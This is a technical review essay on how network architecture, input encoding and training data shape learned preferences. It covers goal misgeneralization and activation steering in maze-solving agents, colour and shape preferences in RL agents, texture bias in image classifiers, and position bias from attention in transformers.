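Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each shown on screen as a mouse, in computer-generated mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. In training, the cheese always lay within a square region at the top right, and the size of that region differed from agent to agent. In testing, the cheese could be anywhere. The agents had no memory, but they received an image of the whole maze at every step, so distant cheese was never hidden from them.

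In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the agent trained with cheese placed somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right of the maze. If the cheese had always been in the corner square, going to the corner would have earned the same reward as going to the cheese. With 25 possible squares, an agent that walked to the corner and stopped would often have missed the cheese. Yet the trained agent still often headed for the top right when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a proxy until the training region was quite large.

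To find out when the agent chose the cheese, Mini and colleagues ran it once in each of 10,000 mazes. The mazes contain no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two squares. In many mazes, the paths from the start to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at a square the researchers call the decision square. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so a rule that always predicts "cheese" has the same accuracy.

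They then tested 11 variables that might predict the outcome better. Ten were distances between the cheese, the decision square and the top right, measured either in steps or in a straight line. The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the grid. For each variable they fitted a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of reaching the cheese as a weighted sum of its inputs, and added a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. Six variables beat the 71.4% baseline on mazes not used in the fitting. All six were distances from the cheese to either the decision square or the top right, and in each case a greater distance predicted less cheese-seeking.

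When they entered the six together, accuracy rose to 84.1%, but some coefficients changed sign. The number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square, for example, now seemed to make the agent more likely to seek the cheese. A reversal like this often means that the variables overlap too much for the regression to divide the credit sensibly. Only three kept their sign across 2,000 random divisions of the data, and those three alone reached 82.4%:

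| Variable | Accuracy alone | Coefficient with all three | Accuracy of the other two | Range of coefficients in 13 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% | −2.286 to −1.212 |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% | −1.606 to −0.276 |
| Straight line, decision square to cheese | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% | −0.745 to +0.150 |

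The strongest of the three is the cheese's distance from the top-right corner. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with two mazes. In one, the mouse detours four squares to get cheese on its way to the corner. In the other, where the cheese is farther from the corner, the mouse won't detour two squares. This effect fits the training data, in which all cheese was near the corner.

### Why straight-line distance should not matter

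The third variable is the one that bears on locality. Langosco and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese that takes n steps to reach is worth

10 × 0.999ⁿ

at the moment of choice. Suppose the cheese lies eight steps away down a straight corridor, and therefore eight squares away in a straight line. In another maze the corridor doubles back, so that the cheese is still eight steps away but only two squares from the mouse, behind a wall. In both mazes it is worth 10 × 0.999⁸, or 9.92. An agent that only discounts steps should treat them alike.

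The reward gives the agent no reason to pass up the cheese at any distance, because the cheese is the only source of reward in the maze. To get a trade-off, suppose training has left the agent with a second goal and it treats the corner as worth 9.95. If the corner is 12 steps away, its discounted value is 9.83. The agent should then take cheese eight steps away (9.92) but go to the corner if the cheese is 30 steps away (9.70). Adding a goal makes the number of steps matter, but straight-line distance still doesn't affect the calculation.

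A fairly simple set of goals might also produce the strongest effect in the table. The researchers considered an agent that gains some reward each turn for being near the top right, values the cheese at a constant amount, discounts future reward, and does not know that the cheese ends the episode. This agent would prefer cheese that is near the corner and few steps away. They doubted that such a model would pass a numerical check, but even if it did, it would not explain the effect of the straight-line distance from mouse to cheese.

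Mistakes along the way don't obviously explain the effect of straight-line distance either. The agent samples its actions from its policy, so a longer path gives it more chances to make a mistake, which may account for some of the apparent effect of steps. For a given number of steps, though, cheese that is closer in a straight line usually lies at the end of a more winding path. If turns caused the mistakes, the agent would reach such cheese less often, but the regression found that it reaches it more often.

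### How firm is the effect?

At the decision squares, the two distances from mouse to cheese have a correlation of 0.886. When two predictors overlap this much, the variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.886²) = 4.65

which makes each coefficient more than twice as uncertain as it would be if the predictors were unrelated. Statisticians often take a factor above 4 as a warning.

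The distance from cheese to corner predicts 77.3% of outcomes on its own, and adding either of the two distances from mouse to cheese raises this to about 82%. If the regression already includes the number of steps from mouse to cheese, adding the straight-line distance raises accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes. An error in the regression's form could explain a gain that small. The regression assumes that the log-odds fall by the same amount with each step. If they fall quickly at first and then level off, the straight-line distance could improve the predictions even if it doesn't influence the agent.

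The coefficient for straight-line distance did keep its sign across the 2,000 divisions of the data and in regressions on 200 random subsets of the variables. But all those divisions used the same 5,239 mazes, so the result could still be a quirk of that sample. A second batch of 10,000 runs was a better test. Most of the results held up, but this time leaving out the straight-line distance from mouse to cheese did not reduce accuracy. In the comments on the forum post, Turner and colleagues say they do not know why.

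The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained share the same architecture, so comparing them provides another check. Mini and colleagues repeated the three-variable regression on 13 of them, including the one they had already studied, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for steps and for distance to the corner were negative in every agent. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from mouse to cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. This effect was strongest in the agent with the 5 by 5 region, where the researchers had first noticed it. A chance finding would produce much the same pattern. The comparison is rough, since 550 mazes are few for such overlapping variables and the regression's penalty can push a small real effect to zero. Still, if convolution reliably produced the effect, it should have appeared more consistently across the agents.

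Editing mazes by hand makes it possible to vary path length and straight-line distance separately. When the researchers lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move, so accidents later on the path cannot explain the drop. Mazes that change the straight-line distance but not the path length are harder to build, and the researchers' few attempts gave mixed results.

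Turner, who supervised the project, later wrote that he would no longer make the straight-line effect a headline result. The paper that followed is inconsistent about this effect. Its main text says that visual proximity activates the agent's pursuit of cheese, but the wording in an appendix is "more cautious" about this distance than about the number of steps. On this evidence, the number of steps and the nearness of the cheese to the corner influence the agent, while the effect of straight-line distance from the mouse is still only suspected, and only in one trained network.

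### Does convolution predict any of this?

Turner had proposed looking for the straight-line effect before the project began, because of the agent's training history. In training, when a move towards the cheese earned reward, the cheese was usually close both in steps and in a straight line, so either kind of closeness could have come to trigger such moves. That would be an effect of training data, and it could occur in a network with no convolutions. The argument that straight-line distance is an easily computed substitute for step distance instead attributes the effect to the architecture. Both explanations imply the same sign, so the regression cannot distinguish them.

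One reader of the forum post was surprised that the distance from cheese to corner mattered so much, given that convolutional layers apply the same filter everywhere. Turner replied that, by the same reasoning, it should be surprising that the mouse tends to go to the top right at all. A single convolution does apply the same filter everywhere, but padding and the fully connected layer let the network as a whole represent position. Weight sharing therefore neither rules out nor predicts the corner effect.

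In the middle of the second block, a unit's field of view extends about 22 pixels from its centre, or between eight and nine maze squares. If the agent relied only on units at that depth to link mouse and cheese, the cheese's influence should drop sharply beyond roughly that distance. The researchers' impression was that it faded smoothly, without a threshold. This is evidence against a hard limit, as is the field-of-view calculation, but locality could still bias the agent towards nearby cheese and produce a smooth decline.

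### Editing the network from inside

The layer in the middle of the second block has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations (the units' outputs). By looking at these grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activations were high where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved with it.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they ran the agent in one maze but replaced the 11 channels' activations with values recorded in another. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, it changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the location matched and in 40% when it differed. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests that they also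 carry something else. The contrast was smaller when averaged over every square of 30 mazes, with action probabilities changing by 0.88% when the location matched and 1.26% when it differed. For 11 other channels picked at random, the changes were similar whether the location matched (0.60%) or differed (0.54%).

The researchers could also steer the agent by setting a single activation in one channel to a high value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored this by the probability of the direct path to each target square, taken as a geometric mean per step:

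(π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1}))^(1/t)

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the score averaged 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11. These scores are per-step probabilities, not chances of reaching the target square. A mouse with a probability of 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a detour about 1% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also register the cheese's location in other ways. Steering worked worst for squares far from the route to the top right.

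In another edit, the researchers recorded the layer's activations with and without the cheese in the maze, and subtracted the difference at every step. This made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese in most of 100 mazes, while adding the difference had no effect. To test whether any disruption of similar size would do the same, Turner and colleagues added random numbers, which made the agent's behaviour incoherent. Subtracting the difference often had the same result as hiding the cheese from the image. A difference recorded in one maze also worked in others, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.

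The pull to the corner also appears in the network's activations. When Mini and colleagues added a similar difference, taken between a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and the same maze without one, the agent headed for that corner more often. Subtracting the difference did not weaken the pull. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined a network from the same family and found that it had a more than 80% probability of moving up in a maze with no cheese. In another maze, with cheese at the bottom left, it had a 69% probability of moving right, and a map of the pixels that influenced the choice highlighted the top right far more than the cheese. These results come from single mazes, so they illustrate the pull but don't measure its size.

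A later analysis of the network that Mini and colleagues had studied found channels in the last convolutional layer that seem to represent directions. One corresponds to "go right". When its activations were high at a decision square, the mouse went right 98% of the time, whether or not the cheese was in the training region. In these cases, the cheese nearly always lay to the right when it was in the region, but only about a third of the time when it was elsewhere. In the rest, the path to the corner lay to the right.

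A companion channel for "go up" behaved the same way. Switching it off raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 52% across 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where upward moves were usually wrong. In training, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner were mostly the same, and these channels seem to have learned a signal that does not distinguish between them.

### A goal, or a belief about where the cheese is?

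The experiments show that the network represents the cheese's location and that this representation influences its choices. They are less clear on whether it represents the cheese as a goal. One reader of the forum post asked why the researchers called the most prominent channel part of the agent's motivation, when it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. Secretly moving a person's keys can change where that person goes without changing what the person wants.

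Turner answered that he used "motivation" to mean whatever part of the computation draws the agent towards a place that tracks the cheese, and that the channel is one component of it. A teammate added that different cheese channels seem to encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions, which a plain record of location would not do. The reader accepted that the edits redirect this agent but doubted that changing beliefs would reliably control an agent that makes complicated plans.

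Under the working definition, a learned value for cheese should persist wherever the cheese is, because moving it changes only how the choice is presented. This agent only partly meets that test, because it pursues cheese placed well outside the training region but does so less reliably as the cheese gets farther from the corner. Some researchers would count such context-dependent tendencies as the agent's values. The edits show what a trained network computes, but not what another architecture would have learned from the same mazes.

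### The missing test

That would take an agent trained on the same mazes with a different kind of network, and no one appears to have trained one. The 13 agents in the regression table had different training regions, but all use the IMPALA design. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later project on a key-collecting agent, used a smaller convolutional network in a different game, and its author notes that a full-size IMPALA or a transformer might develop a different strategy.

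A reader of the regression results offered a small bounty for training DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, on the cheese mazes. He expected it to find the cheese far more often than the original agent did. But DreamerV3 also learns by a different algorithm, so a change in behaviour would not show whether convolution was responsible. A closer comparison would keep the original agent's training algorithm and replace its convolutions with attention, which is not local.

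The straight-line effect is so unstable in the original design that one retrained agent would provide little evidence. The comparison would need several seeds for each architecture, and mazes designed so that the cheese can be at different straight-line distances from the agent but the same number of steps away.

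## Colour, shape and input channels

An agent's input encoding is also part of its architecture, and researchers can change it more easily than they can replace the agent's convolutions. A short calculation shows how the encoding can produce an apparent preference.

### One signal at two scales

Suppose a model must predict a number s, and its input contains s twice, once as it is and once multiplied by 3. Both copies predict the target perfectly. A linear model multiplies each copy by a weight and adds the results:

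f = w₁ × 3s + w₂ × s

Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data, so the model could use the large copy, the small copy or a mixture. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so w₁ always moves three times as far as w₂. If both start at zero, they end at 0.3 and 0.1. The large copy then contributes 0.9s to the output and the small copy 0.1s. This ratio is 9 to 1 because the large copy is three times the size of the small one and is also multiplied by a weight three times as large.

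When the copies conflict, with s = 1 in the large one and s = −1 in the small one, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its sign matches the large copy. Retraining with both copies at the same scale would remove this apparent preference for the first feature.

The result also depends on the starting weights and the optimizer. With starting weights of −0.3 and 0.9, the model's output is zero, as before, and training again adds 0.3 and 0.1. The final weights are 0 and 1, so the large copy has no effect on the output. Adam, a common optimizer that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, would move both weights equally. Starting from zero, both would reach 0.25, and the large copy would contribute three times as much as the other.

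The example depends on the copies being exact. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data in which two correlated features each indicated the right class 90% of the time. Because such features sometimes disagree, some weights fit the data better than others, and a linear model can offset a feature's larger scale with a smaller weight. Their linear models showed little bias towards a feature whose scale had been amplified. Networks with even one layer of nonlinear units were biased towards it, and with enough amplification they relied on it even when it was less accurate than the other feature. The bias grew with depth. Size had a similar effect in images. When the colours of a circle and a square carried the two features, an 18-layer convolutional network relied more on whichever shape was larger.

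Training data can also strengthen a feature. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks, in which the error along feature i shrinks over training time t as

e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present in the data. Tripling a feature's scale multiplies its λ by nine, but λ also grows when more of the training examples share the feature. Features with a large λ are quicker to learn and, if the examples within each group vary, keep more influence after training. The same preference could therefore come from the encoding or from the data.

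### The channel that reveals the line

Most image networks receive colour as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue, so a yellow line on a black background appears in two channels, and an agent can find it through either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek argue that this explains much of the preference Langosco and colleagues observed for yellow gems over red lines.

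They first found a flaw in the original test. The game drew each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrank it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20%. The remaining objects were one to four pixels in size. So an agent that went to the gem may have had no visible red line to choose instead.

Their simplified version uses a 5 by 5 maze without dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew both objects in pure colours and ended the episode when the agent touched either. One training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. In most experiments, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes, and then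 tested each agent in the same 1,000 new mazes.

The study measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. Because an agent can step on the wrong object by accident, the study also included a test with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time, so the study counts reaching one object first 80% of the time as a full preference. It measured competence by episode length, which averaged about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one.

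If an agent detects the line through one channel, what that channel contains should predict its choices. On a black background, the test objects appear as follows:

| Test objects | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line, yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line, yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Red line, green line | Red line only | Green line only |

An agent that relies on the green channel should choose the yellow gem over the red line, because it can't detect the red line. If the line is green, the two objects look equally bright to the agent and differ only in shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that such agents then take the line, so their explanation leaves some role for shape.

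The first results only partly fitted this. On textured backgrounds, most of the 100 agents trained on a yellow line strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred it to the gem, while others still chose the gem. If agents picked a channel at random, the two tests should have given mirror-image results, but the textures were not equally bright in every channel. With plain black backgrounds and 100 new agents, the results for red and green were much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split about evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

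A regression across the agents is a more direct test. Agents that prefer a green line to a red one probably rely on the green channel, so they should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), which is substantial but less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. One agent ranked the green line first, the red line second and the yellow gem third, as if it had learned to value the line's shape and also favoured green.

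The researchers expected no misgeneralization in agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one channel on a black background. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the 100 agents went for the line and half for the gem, which the researchers could not explain. In the red channel, these objects differ only in shape, and the line has the familiar shape. A possible clue is that in another test, some of these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, which is more often than a full preference would produce. They may have been avoiding the other colours, perhaps by treating them as walls. Some agents may likewise have avoided the yellow line because it also appears in the green channel.

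Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. The agents differed only in their random seed, but a few behaved unlike all the others. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in single-channel colours. An unusual preference in a single trained agent may therefore be an accident of its training run.

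### When shape outweighs colour

Brown and Young found a different pattern. Their 8 by 8 mazes held goals in black, red or blue, shaped as a cross, a plus, a diamond or a ring. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then retrained a copy of each agent on each of eight second goals, making 108 agents in all. To compare features, they fitted scores to each agent's choices in the 276 test pairs and averaged them over all objects that shared a colour or a shape.

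On this measure, shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds, so the pattern depends on the particular shape. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature and black had the weakest. The walls in these mazes are also black, so a network can't use black alone to pick out the goal.

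Agents kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, though neither feature brought reward in the second stage. When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it developed little preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond could already find a red cross by its colour. After further training on the red cross, it was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

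### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young predict such preferences with their method, latent policy gradients, which replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers. They fitted it to 298 agents, the original 108 plus 190 trained in mazes with added distractor objects.

The method describes each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes in the tests. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise. A second list, w, holds the ten latent variables, which stand for what the agent has learned so far. A matrix S, the saliency matrix, connects the two lists and gives each object a value:

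v = φ · S w

Values then become choice probabilities. In a maze with objects a and b, the agent reaches a first with probability

P(a) = exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

where the 1 accounts for episodes in which it reaches neither.

The next step simulates training. All ten latent variables start at the same number, and the method adjusts them in 100 small steps to increase

J = p + τ h(p)

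Here p is the probability of reaching the goal of the current stage. The entropy h(p) is largest when p is one half, so it keeps p from approaching certainty, and τ sets how strongly. If there is a second stage, the simulation repeats these steps for the new goal, starting from the values of w at the end of the first stage.

Finally, an outer loop compares the predicted choices with the real ones and adjusts S, τ and the starting value to reduce the error. These comprise 57 numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents, so only the training history differs from one prediction to the next.

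The simulation resembles the example of the scaled copies. Without a distractor, every step moves w in the direction Sᵀφ until the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If S had a 3 for the goal's shape, a 1 for its colour and no links between features, the two latent variables would change in a ratio of 3 to 1, and shape and colour would contribute to the goal's value in a ratio of 9 to 1. In this method, though, the scale factors come from fitting the agents' behaviour, so they do not show whether the input, the network or the training made a feature strong.

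The equations also show how early goals persist. The second stage changes w only in the direction of the second goal, so most of what the agent learned about other features remains. If the two goals share a feature, the second goal's value starts partway to 1/τ, so the new feature gains less.

In the fitted model, the matrix SSᵀ gives the strength of each feature. The cross scores 8.9, the ring and plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. If the latent variables start at zero, the entries for red and cross imply that a red cross gets about two thirds of its value from its shape. For a red diamond, colour supplies slightly more than half of the value, which is the same direction as in the two agents described above.

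Brown and Young scored the predictions by their KL divergence from the observed choices, a measure of error that is zero for a perfect match:

| Way of predicting choices | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| No links between different features | 0.177 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Full method | 0.151 |
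| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The last row shows the lowest error possible for any model that gives each object one score per agent. The full method's error is 79% of the way from that of equal guessing to this limit. In pairs with a clear difference, the method identified the object the agent reached more often 87.7% of the time. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered this figure to 79.0%.

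These accuracy figures come from the same agents that Brown and Young used for fitting, but the average error rose only slightly, to 0.153, when they held out a quarter of the training histories at a time. In a harder test, they fitted the method on agents with one training stage and predicted those with two. The error was 0.185, about half that of equal guessing. Some of the remaining error comes from assuming that an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values, since the error was still 0.125 when they fitted feature scores directly to each agent's choices.

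### Why the two studies disagree

Both groups trained convolutional networks in mazes with the same learning algorithm, but one group's agents mostly followed colour and the other's mostly followed shape. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. In the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, objects were only a few pixels in size and had almost no visible shape. The simplified mazes made shapes visible but used only two, a line and a gem. Brown and Young drew each object in a 16-by-16-pixel square and used a shallower network, with three convolutional layers instead of 15.

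Brown and Young also used different colours, red, blue and green, which fill one channel each. Yellow fills two, so a yellow gem matches the training goal in both channels, while a red line matches it in only one.

The colour of the floor may also matter. On a black floor, a red object appears only in the red channel. On a white floor, where every channel is at its maximum, it is invisible in the red channel and appears as a dark shape in the green and blue channels. A blue object on white would look just as dark in the green channel, so an agent that used only that channel could tell red and blue objects apart only by shape. The floor in Brown and Young's mazes cannot be black, because the walls are. If it is white, the encoding could explain part of their result, but not all of it, since red and blue clearly affected the agents' choices.

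Ramanauskas and Şimşek have the better evidence for an architectural cause. They varied the colours of the objects and backgrounds, and most of the results changed as the channel explanation predicts. But they always supplied colour as red, green and blue. A more direct test would be to recombine the channels so that yellow fills one and red fills two, then retrain the agents. Every agent had the same network design, so their experiments don't test the effect of convolution.

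Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks. They rely on earlier work for this, because they had only one design and could not test it themselves. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested whether a convolutional network would match a pictured object to another of the same shape or to one of the same colour. The network chose the shape match in 68% of cases on one set of pictures and 97% on another. However, it had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in which shape helps to identify objects. The strength of the preference also varied greatly between seeds and over the course of training. The study therefore shows that convolutional networks can learn to prefer shape from photographs, but not that convolution itself favours shape.

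*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) did vary the network, and found the opposite preference. Scimeca and colleagues trained classifiers on simple figures where colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested the classifiers on figures where these cues disagreed. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour, though the preference was least extreme in the convolutional network. The results changed little over ten random starts. Scimeca and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on the cues rather than the architecture, and suggest that networks favour cues with a short description. But all three networks received the same red, green and blue pixels, and this report counts the input encoding as part of the architecture. The result therefore shows that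 a preference for colour does not require convolution, but it does not rule out an architectural cause.

### Texture and shape in image classifiers

A better-studied argument about what convolution favours concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Given an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant". People usually classified the pictures by shape. Many researchers took the preference for texture to be a property of convolutional networks.

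The same paper also contained evidence that the training data mattered. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of the photographs with altered textures, and it learned to rely on shape even though its architecture had not changed. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) later traced the bias mainly to how developers alter the training images. Alterations such as blurring shifted networks towards shape more than changes of architecture or training objective did.

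More recently, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the original test may not have measured texture bias at all. The test's "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline, and they covered the background, so they filled more of the picture than the shape did. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

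Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture, converted pictures to grey, or cut them into squares and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall shape, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. These are the shares of their original accuracy that people and several networks kept:

| | No texture | No overall shape | No local shape | No colour |
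|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |

ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture, and better training removed much of that dependence without any change of architecture. EfficientNet also had a modern training recipe but still lost most of its accuracy without local shape, so training is not the whole explanation. Burgert and colleagues say architecture or limited capacity may play a part.

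The columns are not strictly comparable because, by the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling on the finer grid left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges, and some modern training methods alter images in similar ways. The 80% and 28% for ResNet-50 therefore overstate how much more it relies on shape than on texture. Comparing networks within a column is safer.

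In another experiment, Burgert and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 design and basic training but changed the subject of the images. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. Because the architecture was fixed, these differences must come from the data and the task.

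In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the old test pictures, whose textures people often disagreed about, with a new set called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 pictures in 20 categories, half chosen for a distinctive shape and half for a distinctive texture, and each picture presents only one of the two cues. The old test considered only a restricted set of labels. The new score averages 1/r over the pictures, where r is the rank of the correct label among all the labels a network can give. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the texture and shape scores.

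ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49 on the new ones. The 0.49 does not prove that the network is neutral, because it partly results from the designers' choice of categories and pictures in which both cues were easy to recognize. The new pictures also never set texture against shape, so they show how well a network can use each cue alone, but not which cue it would follow if the two conflicted.

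The same benchmark is more informative about differences between networks. Kim, Lee and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. Methods designed to encourage the use of shape reliably increased shape preference, an effect that was only partly visible with the old pictures. They also compared designs under similar training and found that architecture did make a difference. Swin and CMT, two transformers that combine local details into larger patterns, recognized shapes better than the standard vision transformer.

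## How attention favours early and recent text

Language models often use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in between, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Attention, unlike convolution, is not local, and its formula does not favour any part of a text. Recent theories attribute the pattern to three parts that designers build around attention: the causal mask, residual connections and positional encodings. These theories predict how much each token can influence the output, but not whether that influence produces a preference.

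### The parts around the formula

The causal mask hides later tokens from each token. If all the attention scores are equal, the first token therefore gives all its weight to itself, the second gives half to each of the first two tokens, and the fourth gives a quarter to each of the first four.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output:

X_t = X_{t−1} + Attn(X_{t−1})

Each layer adjusts the tokens' vectors, written X_t after layer t, instead of replacing them. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, Lee (2025) compares repeated mixing of these vectors to stirring dollops of paint, which first form swirls and finally a single colour. Residual connections slow the mixing because they add each token's own vector back after every round.

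One of the simplest positional encodings, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score that grows with distance:

score(i, j) = s_ij − m(i − j)

Here s_ij is token i's score for the content of an earlier token j, and m is a fixed slope. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each step back multiplies a token's weight by e^(−m). With m = 0.69, the weight halves at every step. If four tokens have equal content scores, the last token's attention weights on them, from first to last, are 0.07, 0.13, 0.27 and 0.53.

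RoPE, short for rotary positional encoding, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position, with some pairs rotating faster than others. The attention score between a query and a key then depends on the content of the two tokens and on the difference between their angles, which reflects the distance between them.

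RoPE has no explicit penalty for distance, but *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can still make attention fall with distance. In the paper's simplest case, the model uses only the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions, and queries and keys point in almost the same direction before rotation. The attention weight then falls roughly as e^(−c(i − j)²θ²), where i − j is the distance in tokens, θ is the rotation angle per token and c is a constant. The decline is gentle because θ is typically about 1/10,000, so the exponent is only −0.01c at a distance of 1,000 tokens.

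### Influence as a product of matrices

One layer's attention weights form a matrix A, in which row i contains the weights that token i gives to every token. The second layer averages vectors that the first layer has already averaged, so the product of the two layers' matrices gives each input token's influence after both layers. The last row of this product matters most because the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector.

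Four tokens and two layers of uniform attention are enough to show the effect. After the first layer, token 1's vector still contains only token 1, token 2's is half token 1 and half token 2, and so on. In the second layer, token 4 takes a quarter of each of these four vectors. Token 1's share of the result is

¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.52

Token 2 contributes nothing to the first of the four vectors, so its share is ¼ × (½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.27. Token 3 contributes only to the last two and gets 0.15. Token 4 contributes only to the fourth and gets 0.06. Token 1 has more than half of the influence, even though token 4 gave every token equal attention weight in both layers.

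The cause is the number of routes. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, distinguish the direct path between two tokens from the indirect paths that run through the tokens between them. Token 1 has four routes to token 4's final vector, one through each of the four vectors in the middle, while token 4 has only one. Wu and colleagues count the routes in general. Through T layers, a token d places back has

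C(T − 1 + d, d)

routes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For a token ten places back in a 32-layer network, that is about 1.1 billion. Training can lower the weight that token 4 gives to token 1 directly. But token 4 has no way to separate out what tokens 2 and 3 have already absorbed from token 1, and softmax never gives a permitted token a weight of exactly zero.

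To include the residual connection, replace A with a weighted average of A and the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is. With equal weights, two layers give

(½I + ½A)² = ¼I + ½A + ¼A²

A quarter of the influence skips attention in both layers, half passes through it once and a quarter passes through it twice:

| Route | Weight | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
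| Skips both attention layers | ¼ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Passes through one | ½ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Passes through both | ¼ | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Total influence on token 4 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The total is already U-shaped, although its lowest point is token 3, right next to the end.

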